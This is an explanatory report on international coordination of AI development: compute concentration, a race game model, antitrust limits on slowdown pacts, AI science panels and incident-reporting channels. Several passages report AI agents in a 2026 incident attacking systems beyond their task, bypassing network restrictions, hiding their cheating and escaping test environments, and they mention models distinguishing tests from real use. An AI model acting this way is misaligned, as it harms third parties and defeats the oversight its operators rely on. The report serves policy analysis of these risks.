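# International institutions for coordinating AI development, and how the urgency of AI risk comes to be recognised

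## Why countries would need to coordinate AI development

International coordination of AI development means that governments jointly set limits or safety requirements for the most capable AI systems and create organisations to oversee these agreements. Proposals range from a shared scientific panel to an agency with its own inspectors. By December 2026 governments were discussing AI in many forums, but no international body could inspect an AI developer or order one to stop. People who want such a body point out that AI's worst dangers cross borders, beyond the reach of any one country's laws. People who oppose it doubt that the dangers are so large, or expect that limits would restrain careful countries and let careless ones take the lead.

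The debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A single such model can write software, prove theorems, hold a conversation and operate a computer. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier AI takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the use of thousands of specialised AI chips for several months as large-scale, and few organisations can pay for that.

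Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their compute from cloud companies.

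The United States' lead over China is smaller in models than in chips. American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, according to Quartz, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led its best Chinese competitor by only 2.7 percentage points. So although the United States has most of the chips, it could not count on keeping its lead if it slowed down alone. No third country comes close. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

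An agreement among very few parties would cover most AI development, and everyone else depends on what those parties decide. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Nighat Dad, a former member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, says that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

### Dangers that cross borders

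Misuse is the clearest reason for countries to coordinate AI development. In 2023, when models were far weaker than today's, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues could already cite AI systems that had reinvented dangerous chemicals, and others that searched software for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack targets in a third, so Ho and colleagues think national regulation may fail even inside the country that adopts it. A government can make its own developers withhold help with pathogens, but it gains little if a foreign model supplies the same help online.

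Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This is now called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he fears the same behaviour from more capable agents. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and a small incident cannot confirm it. But the agents did reach systems outside their task, and the internet has no border controls that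 would have let a single government stop them.

A race between developers makes both dangers worse, because testing takes time and a rival may use that time to get ahead. Baker and colleagues list signs that commercial pressure was already having an effect by mid-2025: leading companies fell short of promises to invest in safety, rushed products out and suppressed whistleblowers. Much of their evidence comes from press reports, which are better evidence of what the companies did than of why. But the view that commercial racing raises the risk of serious harm also has support well outside the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei on this point while attacking most of his programme.

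### Why one side's restraint is fragile

A country that slowed its own AI developers would immediately start falling behind its rivals and might get little safety in return. Baker and colleagues give the example of a carelessly built system that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or that escapes control and does damage worldwide. A careful state would still face that risk if a rival were careless.

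Politicians in both leading countries have acted on this reasoning. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists defeated a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would hand America's advantage to China. The Chinese government backed away from its own stricter proposals amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

Companies face the same pressure, although Amodei thinks one firm's example can do some good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies, he writes, then took much more interest in that practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is his account of his own company. Such imitation should work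 best for practices that barely slow a company down. Consistent with this, Anthropic committed by itself in his September plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company, while limits on the rate of progress had to wait for coordination across the industry. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to ask whom a slowdown would favour.

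### Why the companies cannot simply agree

If no firm can safely slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. In the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle to this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks much like one.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in an essay published on 12 September 2026, in which he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI) responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman then said that his company did not need to wait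 for an exemption, and its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the products' four makers in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They want triple damages and an injunction. They argue that subscribers pay for products that keep improving, and get less for their money if the makers agree to improve them more slowly. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, so that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails, but they cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the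 legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The court has yet to decide whether several executives praising one essay amounts to an agreement.

Safety may be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this case arguably bars regulators from weighing added safety against lost competition. Most of the experts whom the Chamber, a business lobby, asked in November opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance, for instance through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells firms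 whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The Chamber quoted only a handful of answers, which is a small sample of the profession.

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks firms still have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. They can share test methods or warnings about flaws and compete as hard as before. But to slow the race, they would need to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI, which would reduce competition between them.

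The US government has shown little wish to help. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that leading firms want protection from challengers (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

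The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If a law required firms to slow down, they would be complying with it and would not need a private agreement. But an American law would not stop Chinese developers from continuing, so the problem would become one for states to resolve.

### A worked example with two states

In an illustrative game with invented numbers, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, since neither pulls ahead and both are harmed by the contest. If only one races, it gets 4 for the advantage it wins, and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, racing gets a state one point more (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both race and end up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. Game theorists call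 this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that if either state races, there is a probability p of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by D. Each state's expected payoff then falls by p × D unless both hold back. With D = 20, the expected loss is 2 when p is 0.1 and 0.4 when p is 0.02.

| What a state gets if... | No disaster | p = 0.1 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| it races alone | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
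| both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| both race | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| it restrains alone | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |

At p = 0.1, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back (3 against 2) and to race if its rival races (0 against −1), which makes this an assurance game. At p = 0.02, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The game changes where p × D equals 1, the amount a state gains by racing against a restrained rival before counting the risk of disaster. With D at 20, that is a 5% chance of disaster.

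Both governments have to believe the risk is above that threshold for either to hold back. Suppose one puts p at 0.1 and the other at 0.02. The sceptical government races whatever the other does. The worried government expects this, and because restraining alone is its worst outcome, it races too.

Even if both states believe in the danger, each has reason to restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the other will keep its word. Let q be the probability one state assigns to the other really restraining itself. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3q + (1 − q)(1 − pD), and racing has q(4 − pD) + (1 − q)(2 − pD). The difference is qpD − 1, so restraint is the better choice only if qpD is greater than 1. At p = 0.1 a state needs to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint, and at p = 0.06 more than 83% confident. The less alarmed the two states are, the better they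 need to be at checking each other. Baker and colleagues accordingly say that any agreement may depend on verification.

These results are sensitive to some of the game's assumptions. One is that a single racer is as dangerous as two. If each racer instead brought an independent 10% chance of disaster, two racers would bring a 19% chance, and the payoff from mutual racing would be −1.8. A state would then do better to restrain itself even if its rival raced, so a treaty would hardly be necessary. Another assumption is that restraint removes the danger. If careful development still carried a 6% chance of disaster, the payoff would be 1.8 from mutual restraint and 2 from racing alone, and the dilemma would return.

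The assumed prize for winning may also be too small. Amodei writes that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so a state that is ahead might pull further ahead. If racing alone were worth 10 before the deduction, p would have to exceed 0.35 before restraint became the best response to restraint. In the original dilemma, repeated play can sustain restraint if each state responds to cheating by racing in every later round and values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But the threat of later racing would not deter a state that could win such a large prize for good in the first round, because there would be no later rounds.

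An agreement between two states may soon not be enough. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so more states may become able to join the race. A third state that raced could cause the disaster by itself, whatever the first two had agreed.

Opponents of international limits can argue in the same terms. If the danger is slight and delay would sacrifice so much medical progress and economic growth that mutual restraint is worth less than 2, both states are better off racing and have no reason to coordinate. Amodei objects instead to treating p as fixed. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models. That would make restraint a matter of degree. He wants slower development but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks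 authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### What an agreement could look like

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A framework convention, such as the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, is a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves binding detail to later protocols. An international agency, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, is a standing organisation that states create to do a defined job, with its own staff and budget. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that is not legally enforceable.

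On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment. (The US government now calls AI in general "super intelligence". Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work.) The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of checks on its own work, including outside evaluators and a board that supervises independently, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Because the accord is voluntary and all six signatories are American, it gives neither Washington nor Beijing any assurance about what the other country's developers will do.

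## Getting to a scientific account of the risk that governments accept

Two rival governments are likely to hold back together only if each believes the danger is serious and knows that the other does too. Individual research papers rarely create this shared belief, because a government that dislikes one paper can cite another. The usual remedy is a panel of experts who read the research and set out what they know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. For climate change, governments also approve the experts' summary line by line. AI has two international panels, but governments do not approve the text of either.

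### How the climate panel works

The United Nations' environment and weather agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are nearly 200 governments. The IPCC assesses existing research and does none of its own. Each cycle begins with scoping, which lets governments shape the questions before the assessment starts. The members agree on the subjects of any special reports and on the focus and structure of every report, according to GERICS, Germany's climate service centre.

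Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Three working groups divide the main assessment into the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it. Each group's bureau (its co-chairs and vice-chairs) picks authors from the nominations and can add other experts known for their publications, according to an older description by Hicks and Ward. The authors work for several years without pay.

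Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. Authors answer these comments in writing, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). The first volume of the sixth assessment, published in 2021, received more than 78,000 comments. Governments then send a last round of written comments on the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most politicians and journalists rely on.

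Finally, delegates meet for several days to go through the summary line by line. All member states have to agree, but the authors judge whether a proposed change is scientifically correct, as GERICS's *IPCC AR6 made easy* describes. A delegation can therefore get a true sentence softened or dropped, but should not be able to add a false one. Governments accept the much longer underlying report as a whole, without negotiating its wording.

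All this takes years. The sixth cycle's first special report, on 1.5°C of warming, came out in 2018. Three more reports followed in 2019, the first volume of the main assessment in August 2021, and the final synthesis in 2023.

### What approval gains and what it costs

The IPCC (2024) calls the approval process a dialogue between the scientists who write a report and the governments that will use it, and says that endorsement underpins the report's authority. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter in a scholarly study of the IPCC, traces approved sentences into ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations. A negotiator whose government approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute that sentence in treaty talks, and it is just as useful that every other government knows this. A government can learn what experts think from a report they publish alone, but not what its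 rivals accept.

Needing governments' approval can make a report's summary less direct. When governments met to approve the sixth synthesis report, Finland tried to have the summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* draws on an account by the only media outlet allowed in the room, and concludes that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia all succeeded in weakening the message. The facts about fossil fuels remained in the underlying report, but far fewer people read that than the summary.

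Governments can also delay a report without disputing its content. In October 2026 the IPCC suspended a week of talks in Addis Ababa that had deadlocked over the timing of its next major report. Many members want the report in time for a UN climate summit in 2028, according to Digital Journal's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026).

A government's approval of a scientific summary does not bind its successors. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC, although earlier American administrations had helped to approve the panel's summaries line by line.

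### The International AI Safety Report

The first AI panel grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the attending governments commissioned a review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, chairs the panel. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 with 96 expert contributors, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Because AI can change a lot in a year, the team added a shorter "Key Update" that October.

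The latest full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. But the writers kept full discretion over the content, and they make no policy recommendations (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

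They find that AI's capabilities have continued to improve, and that safeguards have improved too but can still fail. In 2025, several companies added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

### The UN's scientific panel

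The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. This fulfilled a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted the year before. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly appointed the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States among the two against. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

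In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. These countries depend on others to judge the danger, which is a good argument for having a panel. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released the preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

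The members serve in a personal capacity, and no government approves what they write. They describe the text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full, and it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. They can therefore write plainly and quickly, but a government that dislikes their findings can say it never agreed to them.

The panel's first thematic brief, a short assessment of a single subject, shows how quickly the panel can work. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026, examined the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of that summer. The members used disclosures from both companies and an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bengio, researchers had long warned that three conditions could combine to cause loss of control: a misaligned goal (one the AI system's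 developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), he says that all three had now occurred together in a real system.

The panel is more careful about the future, giving no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. But it adds that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

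In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) think the panel drew the wrong lesson. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. If developers give a system a fixed goal, block the legitimate routes to it and enforce few rules, a harmful shortcut is the logical result. They would rather hold companies liable than look for technical fixes. They also object to the panel's language, such as its description of agents as willingly making a sacrifice for the group.

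Their criticism of the language seems fair, since a careful scientific summary shouldn't need a disclaimer about its own verbs. Their main charge is harder to defend. The panel's press release gives overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson, and the brief discusses liability, while noting that it is difficult to prove causation or make one firm cover a very large loss. Both explanations can also be true, since a company can be negligent in releasing a system that is also hard to control, and a government may want to act on both problems.

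A second brief came out on 22 November, the day before Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The summit aimed to close the gap between growing risks and many countries' capacity to respond, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In the brief, the panel told the majority of UN members, which will never train a frontier model, that they can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build small specialised ones, and put the money into data and skills.

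Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that, according to the panel, countries can avoid many AI risks in this way. That may be true of some risks, such as dependence on a foreign supplier, but it isn't true of attacks from abroad, and the panel itself had noted in September that AI failures can cross national borders. Still, advice on affordable AI probably wins the panel support among the governments whose votes sustain it, and most of its members might lose interest if it told them only about other countries' dangerous AI systems.

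### How far experts disagree

A panel can only report a consensus where one exists. In surveys, experts disagree widely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers. In late 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15% of those contacted. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%. Other respondents got nearly the same question, except that it named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median answer was 10%. The second number should be lower, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome.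 The answers are evidently rough guesses, which a change of wording can double. Still, the worry is not confined to a fringe, since between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the predictions of AI specialists with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The two groups then argued for months, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, and hardly converged. A government that relied on the specialists would put the risk about eight times higher than one that relied on the superforecasters, and neither group could show that the other was wrong. Superforecasters earned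 their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and the specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried about AI.

Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, suggests one explanation for such gaps. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who find the subject unconvincing may not bother to learn its vocabulary.

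All three surveys predate the agent incident of 2026, so they cannot tell us whether it changed anyone's mind.

Public statements vary even more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Chen (2026) reports in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("UN experts rebut AI 'doomsday' talk") that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Part of this gap is about timing. The survey question had no deadline, so someone could agree with Huang about 2030 and still give the survey's median answer of 5%.

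Members of the UN panel also differ in public, at least about tone. At an event in New York on 21 September, covered in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, a journalist asked about statements like Coxon's. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that scientists should work out what is known and unknown, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people had long treated AI risk either as the end of everything or as nothing much, when the truth was more nuanced. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree, and called for a rational global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

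The dispute was milder than the headline suggests, since all three asked for more care about evidence, but Bengio gives severity more weight. Two days later, in a speech that was not a reply to his colleagues, he told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", although the future remained "uncertain and debated" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He also asked for compulsory liability insurance and for frontier AI to be licensed, as medicines are. A scientist is entitled to political opinions, but Bengio leads both international panels, neither of which recommends policies, and a government that opposes licensing could use his speech as a reason to distrust their findings.

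In its September brief, the panel reported that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. This summary is accurate, and averaging the surveys would have produced a number no more reliable than the guesses behind it. But governments can use the summary to justify doing nothing as easily as to justify acting.

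### Choosing a design for an AI panel

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes** | Authors whom working-group bureaus select | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| **Governments' power over the text** | They approve the summary line by line | Their representatives advise | None |
| **Pace** | Several years per cycle | Yearly, with shorter updates | First full report in 2027, briefs in between |

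Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says bodies like the UN's AI panel depend on a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take political realities into account and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. If the balance fails, he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the institution loses authority and declines.

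Line-by-line approval would be risky for AI at present. Under a consensus rule, either of the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, could strike out a finding about its own companies. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government with that attitude might refuse to approve even an accurate summary if it seemed to lead towards a treaty.

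A compromise would be to let experts publish briefs on their own authority and ask governments to approve only a page or two of findings each year. The findings could start with claims that are already well documented, for example that AI agents have broken out of test environments. Governments would probably still fight over any sentence about the likelihood of loss of control. But a short list approved by both the US and Chinese governments would show each what the other admits, which no independent report can do. A list that shrank from year to year, or contained only things that everyone had known for years, would be a sign that the process had failed.

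The speed of scientific assessment matters more in AI than in climate science. The first volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment considered papers accepted by the end of January 2021 and appeared in August, about six months later. The UN panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. On that trend, the tasks they can complete would become 1.8 to 2.8 times as long during a six-month lag, and three to eight times as long between two yearly reports.

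Some of the panel's numbers are already out of date. In July it reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That model used tools such as web search, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. An outdated score does little harm if the panel is using it to show that AI is improving fast, because the newer score shows this too. An outdated list of things that AI cannot yet do is much more harmful if governments plan around it.

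A more serious gap, which faster reports would not have closed, was that the panel could not see what was happening inside AI companies. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents were bypassing network restrictions and trying to hide their cheating. This was a much stronger example of AI systems violating safety instructions than the laboratory experiments that the panel cited in the executive summary of its preliminary report, published on 1 July.

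Much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to the firms that build it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. The panel points out that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and no outside body verifies them. Some newer methods of checking a model's honesty require access to its internal workings, which outsiders rarely get.

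Whoever supplies the evidence or the money may also influence the findings, or appear to. One member of the UN panel works for Google DeepMind. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. The allegation comes from one outlet's investigation, and a tie to a donor does not show that anybody changed a finding. But the panel cannot draw authority from government approval, so its authority depends almost entirely on its reputation for independence. Publishing every member's and donor's interests would be an easy way to protect that reputation.

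Giving the panel a right to see unpublished test results would be harder, because the companies would worry about trade secrets and the host governments about national security. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the panel's mandate comes up for review only in 2027 or 2028, although member states can propose resolutions at any time. Until member states grant this right, the panel will learn of most dangerous behaviour only when a company or a victim decides to report it.

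## Warning other countries of serious incidents

Governments that rely on companies to volunteer information about dangerous AI behaviour may learn of it too late to protect themselves. An incident-reporting agreement requires any party that has an accident to tell the others. Rivals often agree to this before anything else, because giving a warning takes little effort and doesn't limit anyone's development.

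Trump agreed with China in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, even though his administration opposes global governance of AI. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A warning can also protect the country that gives it. If an AI agent in an American data centre accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from the United States. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, think governments that distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. Promptly admitting the accident might prevent retaliation.

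### What nuclear powers agreed to

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which opened on 30 August. The link, nicknamed the "red telephone", was a teleprinter line with a radio circuit as backup. Each government promised to keep its end working at all times and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send any messages.

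On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American planes flying towards the fighting were only going to investigate an attack on an American ship. But the two sides had no duty to warn each other until a separate agreement in September 1971, in which they promised to give immediate notice of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war.

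The Chernobyl accident led to a much broader duty to warn other countries, and did so much faster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It came into force a month later.

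The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people in another state. The country responsible must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details such as the probable cause and the weather as it learns them. Every party names a contact point available around the clock. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

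One weakness is that the country where the accident happens decides whether it meets this description. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source, and no state sent a notification. Other European countries learned of the release only from their own instruments, as Sweden had learned of the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

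No tool detects AI incidents as well as radiation detectors detect nuclear accidents. The closest substitutes are victims' security records and outside researchers such as Transluce, a nonprofit that in September 2026 published evidence of OpenAI agents trying to break into websites as early as 6 March. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, notes that this was months before any incident publicly known at the time.

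A reporting system also needs a way to tell a minor fault from an emergency. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale, which grades events from 1 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl was rated 7, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was rated 5. Regulators consider the harm to people and the environment, the loss of control over radioactive material inside the plant, and the failure of protective layers. Because failed protection counts by itself, a near miss can get a rating.

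An AI scale could work the same way, with separate scores for the damage an AI system did and for the safeguards it got past. But governments should warn others without waiting for a reliable rating. Japan provisionally rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4, then raised the rating to 5 within a week and to 7 only after a month.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on the AI channel at a summit in Washington in late September. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using its new name for AI. China's State Council used a nearly identical sentence but wrote "AI incidents". The difference is probably harmless, since both governments mean AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sentences.

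The bigger problem is how much the two governments left undecided. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The announcements also did not specify which office calls which, how quickly, or what a government may withhold. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The July attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because the victim was a private company and the damage was small.

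There is no public sign that the channel works yet. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the preparatory talks, still described it as something the two sides "had agreed to establish", in The Straits Times' paraphrase. The 1963 hotline opened ten weeks after the signing. By 5 December, ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither government had announced that the AI channel was open, though they may have connected it quietly.

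Even a working line doesn't help if the other side won't answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. This suggests that both saw room for improvement.

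Channels can also disappear when governments change. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that an earlier set of official AI talks, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American administration changed. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical value in them. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea.

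Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would use the new contacts to seek some limits on AI development in both countries. Brookings considers this the wrong approach, because it would turn talks about reducing risk into an arms-control negotiation. That seems right, at least for the incident channel. Each side can admit an accident without conceding anything about how fast it may develop AI, and it might stop admitting accidents if the other used them as arguments for limits.

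### The July 2026 escape and who knew about it

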